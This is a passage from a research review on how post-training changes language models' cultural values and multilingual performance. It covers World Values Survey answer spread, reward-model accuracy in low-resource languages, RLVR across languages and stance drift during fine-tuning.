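spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do. The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the assistant was Tülu 3, whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio from 1.22 to 0.59, and the later stages hardly changed it. The table separates WEIRD countries from the rest.

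| Version | Correct predictions | Spread ratio, WEIRD countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, further tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers varied too much, by about a fifth in both groups of countries. After supervised fine-tuning, they varied too little, by 19% in WEIRD countries and 57% in the others. The size of the error therefore stayed about the same for WEIRD countries but grew much larger for the others. This gap between the two groups appeared at the first stage of post-training and persisted afterwards.

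Ziaei then tuned the DPO version on answers to 15 other survey questions. Its predictions became more accurate, but the gap grew. The model's answers kept 11% of the human spread for Nigeria, 16% for Ethiopia and 25% for Kenya, compared with 70% to 87% for the five WEIRD countries. It was still right more often about Nigerians (61%) than about Americans (53%). A model can score well by giving nearly everyone the most common answer.

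One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, in every country. The human average was 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya. A developer has good reason to want an assistant that condemns domestic violence wherever the user lives. But a researcher who used this model to study attitudes in Kenya would conclude that everyone there thinks wife-beating is never justifiable. Because the model was prompted to answer as a particular person, this is closer to a test of its ability to predict that person's answer than of its own norms.

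A ratio below 1 isn't always a fault, because a short description can't determine a person's answer, and even the best possible single guess for each person would vary much less than people's answers do. Ziaei estimates that such guesses would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The estimates are fairly similar for Nigeria (31%) and the United States (41%), but the survey-tuned model kept 11% of the spread for Nigeria and 73% for the United States. Limited information in the descriptions therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two countries.

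Accuracy is less useful here, because always giving the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, more often than the base model or any of the three Tülu versions before the survey tuning. Some of the wide spread in the base model's answers may be noise. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the overall distribution of the base model's answers was closer to people's than that of any later Tülu version.

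The gap was at most 0.08 in Qwen 3.5 9B, compared with 0.20 to 0.43 in all the other post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. Qwen's equal spread doesn't mean that it represented every country well, since it was right only 38.4% of the time before survey tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on the survey, it was right 53% of the time and kept 68% of the spread in both groups, which shows that tuning on survey answers doesn't always produce a country gap. Ziaei did not test Qwen's base model, so the effect of Alibaba's own post-training is unknown.

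How the question is asked also affects the results. Ziaei had GPT-4o state the probability of each answer, then drew one answer at random according to those probabilities. The spread ratio rose from 0.77 to 1.32 in WEIRD countries and from 0.49 to 1.35 in the others. This removed the gap between the two groups, but the answers now varied too much and accuracy fell by 12 points. GPT-4o evidently could produce varied answers for non-WEIRD countries but didn't when it had to give a single reply. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when three models had to predict a group's opinions. On 37% of the questions, the answer to which the models assigned the highest percentage differed from the one they were most likely to give.

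### Local customs and personal preferences

If post-training always made models more Western, it might be expected to make them favour individual choice over custom. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested this trade-off in *Whose Norms?* with scenarios that set a local custom against a personal preference. For example, a guest at a meal in India could wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot. They generated 318,720 variations from two collections of cultural norms by changing the people's ages, genders and countries, and who preferred what.

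Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B put the personal preference first much more often, and Qwen 3 4B slightly more often. It made Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B follow the custom more often, with the larger change in Mistral. After tuning, Llama allowed the personal preference in about a third of cases and Mistral in fewer than one in a hundred.

Borah and colleagues compared these results with the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it trained Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might encourage a model to respect what the user wants. The developers of Mistral and DeepSeek describe little beyond training on instructions. This difference in training could plausibly explain the results, but the descriptions are too general to test that.

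The results count against a uniform shift towards individualism, but they don't show that Mistral's answers became more Indian or more Nigerian. A model that always recommends the custom may only be applying a stereotype. Borah and colleagues put similar scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, who agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Someone in Kano who asks whether she may politely refuse a second helping probably knows that her neighbours would disagree about it, but Mistral's answer wouldn't reflect that disagreement.

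On average, the tuned models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Llama allowed the most freedom to depart from custom in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Bangladesh and South Sudan were among the five countries where it allowed the least. These figures are for finished assistants, so the pattern could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

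### Is the Western lean a product of the questionnaire?

Many studies of finished assistants report that their answers resemble those of Western populations. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, argue that this result may depend heavily on the test. They used ten survey questions that place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal freedom and tolerance. They asked 12 models the questions in English, with 30 introductions in neutral, friendly and combative tones.

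All ten models that they could place on the map landed in the self-expression half, as in earlier work. But changing the tone moved one model by as much as 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between introductions) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. In those cases, a single test can't reliably distinguish the model from the others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had already found that cultural results were unstable across formats, and that a model's alignment with a culture on some issues did not predict its alignment on others.

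Two cases lead Nguyen and Ahmad to attribute the Western lean less to training data than to the ten-question English test used to measure it. AceGPT's developers post-trained it on Arabic text, so it might be expected to land near Arab countries. But it refused to answer the question about national pride, so they couldn't place it. When they filled in the middle of the scale for the missing answer as an illustration, it landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Three Qwen 2.5 models, which Alibaba had trained heavily on Chinese text, all landed in the self-expression half.

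Nguyen and Ahmad's evidence supports caution about exact positions better than it supports this explanation. A refusal doesn't show AceGPT's values, and the position that includes an invented answer shows little more. Qwen's result could come from the test, from English text in its training, or from post-training examples that other companies' models wrote. Nguyen and Ahmad tested only in English, so they couldn't check whether the lean would disappear in Arabic or Chinese, and they leave that question open.

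The noise ratio is also limited because it compares noise with the differences between models. If all the models leaned the same way by the same amount, the ratio would be high even though the lean was real. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that one model is more Western than another, but it provides little evidence about whether models in general are more Western than people.

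There is some evidence that the language of the test matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that answers to prompts in English, Czech and German were closer to Western surveys than to those from Iran or China, though how much closer varied between models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a Western default, but again used a small set of multiple-choice questions in English, so the same objection applies.

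### What the objection means for before-and-after comparisons

A comparison of two versions of a model has some protection from this problem. Let L be a model's true lean towards Western opinions and t the lean that the test adds. Using 0 for the base model and 1 for the assistant, the measured change is

(L₁ + t₁) − (L₀ + t₀) = (L₁ − L₀) + (t₁ − t₀)

If the questionnaire adds the same lean to both versions, t₁ − t₀ is zero and the measured change is correct. It is wrong only if post-training changes how the model responds to the test, which can happen. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion with all 30 introductions. A base model would probably answer them, so the two versions would be answering different sets of questions.

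| Comparison | Material | Prompt languages | How the objection affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladon and Bent | 31 stories, 28 pairs of countries | English, French, Chinese | Little effect on Qwen's direction, more on the sizes of shifts |
| Borah and colleagues | 318,720 scenarios | English | Little effect on the finding that directions differ |
| Ziaei | 6 survey questions | English | Moderate effect, mainly because there are so few questions |
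| Ryan and colleagues | 245 survey questions | English | Largest effect, because certainty can look like agreement |

Bladon and Bent tested three languages and did not use a values survey. Qwen still preferred China under three other wordings of the question. The objection applies more to the sizes of their shifts, because these changed so much when the models could explain themselves. Borah and colleagues used only English, but a bias that the test adds equally to every model could not make Llama and Mistral move in opposite directions.

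Ziaei used only six questions, compared with Nguyen and Ahmad's ten, and a different six might produce a smaller country gap. But Ziaei measured how much answers vary rather than where they fall on a map, so the result would not change if the test shifted every answer by the same amount. English prompts also do not explain well why Nigeria ranks last. More than half of the World Values Survey's Nigerian interviews were in English, yet Nigeria kept less of its variation than Indonesia or Ethiopia did.

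The objection most weakens the oldest result, the shift towards Americans in Llama 2 and Mistral. That survey had 245 questions, so its length is less of a concern than the way post-training concentrates a model's probabilities. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) shows how much the spread of a model's answers can matter. It compared five assistants with people in 18 regions, using a survey by the Wellcome Trust and Gallup. Average agreement was 86.3 out of 100 for Western Europe and 80.6 for West Africa. A simple statistical correction, fitted to all the groups together with no separate adjustment for West Africa, barely changed Western Europe's score (85.7) but raised West Africa's to 89.4. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from how the models spread their answers over the options. Even before the correction, Claude 3.5 was closer to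 West Africans (90.7) than to North Americans (83.2).

The gap between the models' answers and Chinese opinion may have another cause. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that Chinese answers differ from those of most other countries, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, seems to give a roughly average international view. A model that moved towards that average would move away from Chinese opinion without moving towards American opinion in particular.

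## Training experiments on ability across languages

Ryan and colleagues compared finished assistants that differed in many ways at once, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the training languages. Researchers can isolate it with a training experiment, in which they start several runs from the same model, change only the language of the examples or the training method, and give every run the same test. They use small models to make so many runs practical. The models trained in the experiments below have at most 11 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial assistants.

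### How well reward models judge other languages

Preference tuning can teach a model to write good Hausa replies only if the reward model can tell them from bad ones. The usual test gives the reward model a prompt with a better and a worse reply, and counts how often the better one scores higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind outside English. They translated about 2,900 comparisons into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and tested 25 reward models. In these languages, chatbots acting as judges did 3% worse on average than in English, while dedicated reward models and models tuned with DPO did more than 8% worse. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, while that of a dedicated reward model built on Llama 3.1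 8B ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish.

Those models are now old, though *mR3* (2025) still described reward models as worse outside English. The larger limitation is M-RewardBench's choice of languages, none of which counts as low-resource according to *Lost in Translation* (2026). The benchmark therefore provides little information about Hausa. *Lost in Translation* adds Bengali and Kazakh to its own test of judges that also handle images.

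*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found a bias that this kind of test can't detect. The study gave eight judges and reward models the same prompts and replies in 23 languages. Replies tended to score higher in languages with less text in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the dedicated reward models. One of these models ranked 93% of the English safety comparisons and 87% of the Ukrainian ones correctly. Yet with a single passing score for both languages, 23% of the English replies passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One poor reply scored −4.5 in English and +3.6 in Ukrainian. The models tended to give higher scores to text they predicted less well, but this didn't explain the whole difference between languages.

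Whether this generosity affects training depends on how the developer uses the scores. Many reinforcement learning methods have the model write several replies to each prompt and then calculate

advantage = (score of the reply − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If all the replies to a prompt are in Ukrainian and each gets 8 extra points, the group's average also rises by 8 and the advantages stay the same. But if some of the replies are in English, the Ukrainian ones gain an unearned advantage, and the model may learn to switch languages for a better score, a possibility Zhou and colleagues warn about. A fixed score cutoff is also a bad way to select training examples, because more poor examples would pass in languages with less text.

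### Where the 50% figure comes from

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) give a much more pessimistic figure in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. They argue that reward models are only 49% to 50% accurate in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance, and that post-training therefore can't make up for what pretraining lacks. They cite two sources. One is M-RewardBench, which covers 23 better-resourced languages, but the figure comes from the other.

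Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, machine-translated a set of English comparisons about helpful and harmless replies into other languages. They trained a multilingual reward model on the translations to use in tuning Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy averaged 63.3% across English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and 49.4% across Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu. A second version, trained with a technique meant to strengthen reward models, averaged 65.9% and 49.9% on the same two groups.

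Machine translation could have produced much of that result. If the translation software garbles both replies, a reward model can't reliably pick the better one, and its accuracy will be close to 50% however well it handles the language. The reward model was also weak in the high-resource languages, where it was wrong more than a third of the time. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from this one study and needs replication, but elsewhere in the paper they state that it holds regardless of model scale, which a single experiment with a small model can't establish. Such reward models can also be improved, as *Relic* (2025) does for Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia by adding examples from better-resourced Indian languages to the prompt.

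If a reward model really were that inaccurate in Hausa, its scores would be useless for teaching preferences in Hausa. Suppose it judges 10,000 pairs of replies, and each verdict moves the assistant one small step towards the reply it prefers. With accuracy a, the expected number of steps in the right direction, minus those in the wrong direction, is

10,000 × a − 10,000 × (1 − a) = 10,000 × (2a − 1)

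| Accuracy | Steps in the right direction | Steps in the wrong direction | Net progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 63.3% | 6,330 | 3,670 | 2,660 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 49.4% | 4,940 | 5,060 | −120 |

Chance alone typically shifts the net result by about 100 steps in either direction, so −120 is hard to distinguish from zero. Doubling the number of comparisons would double the 2,660 but leave the zero unchanged. Training would still change the assistant, because the assistant could pick up any consistent quirk of the reward model, such as a tendency to score long replies higher.

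The calculation leaves out transfer between languages. Accurate verdicts on English replies might improve Hausa replies even if every verdict on Hausa were random.

### Equal amounts of data, unequal gains

Shen and colleagues also tested how much post-training helped high-resource and low-resource languages. The base model gave harmful replies about equally often in both groups. The researchers then trained it on similar amounts of translated safety data in all ten languages, using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Both methods made the model safer, but supervised fine-tuning helped the high-resource languages about twice as much, and RLHF barely helped the low-resource ones.

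The gap in helpfulness grew even more in Meta's own assistant, Llama 2 Chat. The share of test prompts that got a relevant reply rose from 33.0% to 90.8% in the high-resource languages and from 24.8% to 36.8% in the low-resource ones, widening the gap from 8 points to 54. Meta didn't disclose which languages its post-training data contained, so unequal data may explain much of the increase. The safety experiment is the better test of whether a language that starts ahead gains more from the same training, because it used the same amount of data in each language. However, the machine translations into Hausa were probably worse than those into Spanish.

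Shen and colleagues attribute the unequal gains to the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. To test this, they repeated the supervised fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 that had received extra multilingual pretraining. The rate of harmful replies fell by another 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, while relevant replies increased slightly more in the high-resource group. The extra pretraining improved the results without narrowing the gap, which is weak support for their explanation.

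### Preference tuning with a better reward model

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere got better results with a stronger reward model and languages that had more text. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages. Their reward model worked about as well outside English, agreeing with GPT-4 Turbo's rankings 87.9% of the time in English and 87.3% on average across the languages.

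To train Aya, researchers translated 50,000 English prompts and collected two replies to each. One model replied directly in the target language, while another replied in English and software translated its reply. A reward model ranked the translated reply lower 91% of the time, so the training also taught Aya to avoid the stilted phrasing of translations.

Dang and colleagues then varied the languages in the preference data and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each new model with the original Aya. The model trained on English alone won 46.3% of comparisons in languages absent from its preference data, which can still be an improvement because some comparisons are ties. The model trained on the same number of prompts spread over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese won 54.9% in languages absent from that mix. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new replies during training,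 carried over to other languages better than DPO, by up to 8.3 points.

A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to spread it over several languages than to spend it all on English. These win rates don't show whether the gap between languages narrowed, because each one compares a model with an earlier version of itself in the same language. Lucas and colleagues cite this study for a gain of only 2.4% in low-resource languages, but that figure matches a result from Shen and colleagues. Dang and colleagues tested no language as poorly resourced as Hausa.

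### Rewards that a program can check

A program that checks a sum is as accurate in Hausa as in English, so RLVR avoids the problem of unreliable reward models. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used RLVR at Apple to measure how far training in one language helps in others. They trained nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families on maths and logic puzzles, either in one of 11 languages or in all of them equally. They used GRPO, which relies on the advantage formula above, with eight replies to each puzzle.

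These are the average gains in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training. The runs also rewarded the models for reasoning in English, whatever the puzzle's language.

| Language of the training puzzles | Gain in English | Gain in Telugu | Gain in Swahili | English gain minus Swahili gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 18.9 | 17.3 | +8.6 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
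| Swahili | 20.4 | 18.7 | 32.2 | −11.8 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 22.6 | 20.7 | +3.1 |

Training on English puzzles alone gave Swahili more than half of the gain it got from Swahili puzzles. Performance in Swahili improved a lot but fell a further 8.6 points behind English. Training on Swahili puzzles narrowed the gap and still gave English most of its possible gain. When all the languages had equal shares of the training data, English gained only 3.1 points more than Swahili, and Bengali gained slightly more than English. Equal training favoured the leading language much less here than in the experiment with Llama 2.

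The advantage of training in the weaker language shrank on kinds of puzzles that weren't in the training data. Swahili training raised Swahili accuracy on these puzzles by 7.4 points, compared with 5.9 for English training. Much of what the models learned from Swahili puzzles apparently applied only to the types they were trained on.

During training, Dobler and colleagues also made a type of puzzle harder when a model got more than 70% of recent attempts right, and let it become easier when the model got fewer than 10% right. The models therefore kept getting problems they could sometimes solve. A developer who translates a set of hard English problems into Swahili without adjusting the difficulty may see a smaller gain.

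Post-trained Qwen 3 models lost much of their ability on tasks with English content after further training in Swahili or Telugu, though they kept their ability in the training language. Losses on hard maths were more widespread. Averaged over the 11 single-language runs, the post-trained Qwen 3 4B's score fell by 15.7 points to 22.1% in the training language, and by 20.7 points in other languages. The base version's score rose by 14.1 points to 17.5%. Training on English puzzles mostly prevented the losses, and the multilingual mix did so less reliably. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once. They also used the same settings throughout, so more careful tuning might avoid some of the losses.

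An earlier experiment had suggested that English was a poor choice of training language. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems and tested it on school maths in ten languages. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy was 71.5% with German problems and 62.7% with English ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the results were nearly the same (46.3% and 45.2%). German training also beat English training in the Apple experiment, but only by about one point averaged over the 11 languages. German's advantage probably depends on the model and the problems. Huang and colleagues used only well-resourced training languages, so their result doesn't show that low-resource data would work as well.

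### Which language the model reasons in

The model that Huang and colleagues trained on German problems stopped reasoning in German. On a test of 500 harder problems, none of its solutions to the German questions stayed in German. For example, it reasoned about a bake sale question in English with a few German words mixed in. When the researchers instructed the model to use the question's language and rewarded it for doing so, its average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, below the 55.7% of the model trained on English problems.

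In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this trade-off through several stages of post-training. They started with Alibaba's released version of Qwen 3 4B, which was already post-trained, and gave it 70 competition problems with 16 attempts at each. They counted a solution as a full success only if it was correct, its visible reasoning was mostly in the language of the question, and it finished before the limit without getting stuck in a loop.

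Next they fine-tuned the model on about 43,000 worked solutions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, most of them machine translations from English. They then started two reinforcement learning runs from that version, using problems in the same six languages. One run rewarded only correct answers, while the other also rewarded the model for staying in the language of the question. The table gives averages for the five languages other than English.

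| Stage | Correct | Reasoning in the question's language | Unfinished | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Then rewarded for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Then rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

The released model averaged 39.8%, with large differences between languages. It almost always reasoned in the language of the question for Chinese and Russian, but almost never for Spanish, French and Arabic. Supervised fine-tuning corrected this, but the model then often repeated itself without finishing. Both kinds of reinforcement learning stopped the repetition and reached about the same accuracy. The only large difference was that the model rewarded for correctness alone went back to reasoning in English.

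Li and colleagues had to change the language reward partway through. At first they used

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × language

where each term runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer written entirely in Arabic earned 0.3, and such wrong but compliant answers came to collect between 44% and 82% of all the reward paid. They then switched to

reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × language)

The reward was now 0 for a wrong answer, 0.7 for a correct answer in English, and 1 for a correct answer in Arabic. The two runs also differed in batch size and permitted reply length, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 91-point gap in language use.

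The language reward lowered accuracy very little compared with the other run, but both final models were about 16 points less accurate than the released one. Fine-tuning on English solutions alone caused a similar loss, so mixing languages was probably not the reason. The released model would be better for a Spanish speaker who reads English well or wants only the final number, but a pupil who needs to follow the solution in Spanish would be better off with the model trained with the language reward.

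All five languages in the table have plenty of text. Swahili appeared only in the test of the released model. That model solved 54% of the problems in Swahili at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 93% in English, but never while reasoning in Swahili. A language reward alone may not fix that, because training can reinforce only what a model sometimes does. Dobler and colleagues used such a reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial reasoning was already in the language. Chinese was the only language other than English to qualify in most of the post-trained Qwen 3 models. Where they could make the comparison, reasoning in the user's language lowered average accuracy by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, with the largest drops in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

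### Fluent Norwegian from a clumsy judge

Developers who lack native examples usually translate English ones, and the model then learns to write like a translation. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, found a way to avoid this in Norwegian, which has about 5 million speakers and no hand-written collection of instructions and answers. Their method has three steps:

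1. Pretrain the model on enough Norwegian text that it writes fluently.
2. Fine-tune it briefly on 1,000 English examples, so that it learns to answer requests.
3. Give it translated prompts, let it write eight replies to each, and have another model score them. Training then favours the replies that score above the group's average.

The prompts are translated, but the model learns only from its own Norwegian replies, which are already fluent. The judge scores these replies for overall quality, with a good English answer for reference, and doesn't have to write any Norwegian.

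In 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, five native speakers rated the new method's replies more fluent than those of a model fine-tuned on translated answers to the same prompts. Against Mistral Nemo, the model used as the judge in training, the figure was 91.8%. Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different judges, whose own fluency ranged from 39% to 84% on an automatic scale. The resulting models all scored between 92% and 94%. Translating the 1,000 examples in the second step into Norwegian lowered the score from 94.2% to 91.0%. Translated data may therefore be one cause of the grammar losses in released models.

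A fluent answer can still be inaccurate, and the English reference answers could still influence which views the model expresses. The method replaces native post-training data, but it still needs a base model that writes the language well and a judge that understands it. All eight judges scored at least 86% on a test of reading Norwegian. Many languages with plenty of text but few labelled examples might meet both conditions, but Hausa might not. A judge that couldn't tell good Hausa from bad would provide a signal no more useful than the coin toss in the calculation above.

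### When the gap widens and when it narrows

Huang and colleagues' school maths results show how differently the same training can affect two languages in which a model is weak. The table gives Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Language | Base model | After training on English | After training on German | Gap to English: before, after English, after German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
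| English | 63.4% | 85.8% | 91.0% | – |
| Thai | 17.6% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 46, 25, 16 |
| Bengali | 1.2% | 47.5% | 63.3% | 62, 38, 28 |
| Swahili | 7.3% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 56, 76, 75 |

Bengali had the lowest starting score, 1.2%, and gained the most, even though the training data contained no Bengali. The base model probably had far more ability in Bengali than this score reflected, since supervised fine-tuning on English problems alone raised it to 26.2%. The model seems to have had little hidden ability in Swahili. The outcome also depends on the base model. Training SmolLM 3 on English raised its English score from 29.3% to 87.3% but its Bengali score only from 5.7% to 22.2%, so Bengali fell much further behind.

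In these experiments, the language with the higher score didn't always gain more. A language can catch up if the base model already understands it reasonably well, even if its initial test scores are poor. If the base model understands little of the language, training in English usually leaves it further behind, although its scores may still rise. Training in the weaker language can reverse this, as it did for Swahili in the Apple experiment, if the rewards are accurate and the model can solve some of the problems. Developers then need to check that the model hasn't lost other abilities.

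The choice of reward can also narrow the gap between languages in correct answers while widening the gap in explanations that users can read. For example, a model rewarded only for correct answers may solve more problems posed in Arabic by reasoning in English. This helps Arabic speakers who need only the answer, but not those who need an explanation they can read.

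## Training experiments on values

Training experiments can also show where a model's opinions come from and how much data it takes to change them. If a thousand good examples could move an assistant's answers about family life towards the views of people in Kano, a university there could afford to produce them, even if it could never pay for the text needed to make a model fluent in Hausa.

### Fine-tuning sets stances early

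Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) with supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning. They saved copies of each model during training and had each copy answer 550 questions five times. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of chatbot prompts written by people in 75 countries, and covered 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

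They used two measures for each stage of training:

drift magnitude = average probability of a stance at the end − average probability at the start

drift time = steps needed to get close to the stance's highest or lowest level / all steps in the stage

If neutral answers rise from 30% to 68%, for example, the drift magnitude is 0.38. If they reach 68% after 90 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

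Fine-tuning the smaller Llama 3 on WildChat, about 256,000 examples from people's English conversations with ChatGPT, raised neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, with almost all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, about 47,000 examples written by an older OpenAI model, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. In both cases the model moved towards the most common stance in its examples. On the topics tested, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

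The answers in both datasets came from OpenAI's models, so a developer anywhere who fine-tunes on them passes on the stances of an earlier American assistant, even though neither dataset was compiled to teach opinions.

Preference tuning changed the models' stances much less than fine-tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues continued from the fine-tuned models with two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference copy of the model, and it largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred reply leads by a set margin. The researchers describe the drift as minimal to none. That slightly overstates the result, since SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, but on most topics the stances from fine-tuning remained.

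The researchers suspected that the data were responsible. In most pairs, the preferred and the rejected reply took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. A rater's choice between two polite, neutral answers about immigration, for example, provides no training signal to change the model's position.

### When the two replies disagree

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data always marked the supporting reply as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing reply. The table shows how much support on immigration rose in the smaller Llama 3 model.

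| Method | Ordinary data (UltraFeedback) | Replies that disagree, support preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Clear disagreement between the replies made a very large difference with DPO but no visible difference here with PPO or SimPO. The two columns may start from different fine-tuned models, so small differences between them mean little. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, and a weaker penalty did allow more movement. They attribute SimPO's result to its margin. Ordinary preference tuning therefore leaves stances alone partly because the replies are similar and partly because of the method used.

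DPO also worked better at increasing the model's support for immigration than its opposition. The fine-tuned model already expressed support fairly often, and training that favoured support made it the dominant stance. Opposition was rare at first, and training that favoured it moved the model only part of the way. This looks a little like cumulative advantage, where the more common opinion gains more, although a view that starts ahead will finish ahead even if both gain equally. The result suggests that a developer who wants to add a view the model seldom expresses should do so during supervised fine-tuning, or plan to collect more comparisons for DPO.

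These results all come from English answers by small models. Bhatia and colleagues did not compare the models' stances with those of any population, so a shift towards neutrality on immigration does not show that a model moved closer to the views of Americans or Nigerians. They also did not study pretraining.

### Cognitive biases follow the base model

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from consistent reasoning. One is the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same. Another is anchoring, where people who are first asked whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget to something tend to name a higher figure than they would have without seeing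 the 74%.

The researchers scored 32 such biases from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers with and without the misleading element. They then fine-tuned the base versions of two open models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on their own usual datasets and, in separate runs, on each other's, with three random seeds for each combination. If the fine-tuning data caused the biases, models with the same data should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining caused them, models with the same base should.

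The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. The silhouette score measures how much closer the members of a group are to each other than to outsiders, where 1 means perfect separation and values near 0 mean none. Grouping the models by base gave a score of 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Even the highest score is low, which means the groups overlapped a good deal. In a more detailed comparison based on individual test scenarios, the fine-tuning data also had a detectable effect, about half as large as that of the base (0.034 against 0.066).

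The biases hardly appeared before fine-tuning. On one test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, the base models scored 0.04 and −0.03. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. Most versions kept the same direction of bias when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, so the base model largely determined the direction.

OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in their pretraining text, so "pretraining" here includes the effects of all three. Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This could make the base model's influence look larger, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

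The two sets of findings are compatible. Stances are explicit in fine-tuning data, since WildChat has many answers to questions like those on the test, and most are neutral. But an example answer about a budget rarely shows whether an irrelevant number influenced it, so the model gets little consistent training on anchoring and keeps its habits from pretraining. The researchers also asked different questions. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far data moved a given base model, while Itzhak and colleagues asked whether the base model or the data better explained the differences between finished models.

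Cognitive biases are also not regional norms. Someone who accepts the 90% survival rate but refuses the 10% mortality rate is inconsistent by her own standards wherever she lives, whereas calling parenthood a duty to society is not a mistake. A few of the 32 biases, such as favouring one's own group, are closer to norms. But the experiment did not compare any model with the people of a country, so it can't show that pretraining fixes regional norms. It does show that a model's behaviour after fine-tuning may depend on the base model in ways nobody could see beforehand.

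### Raters need something to choose between

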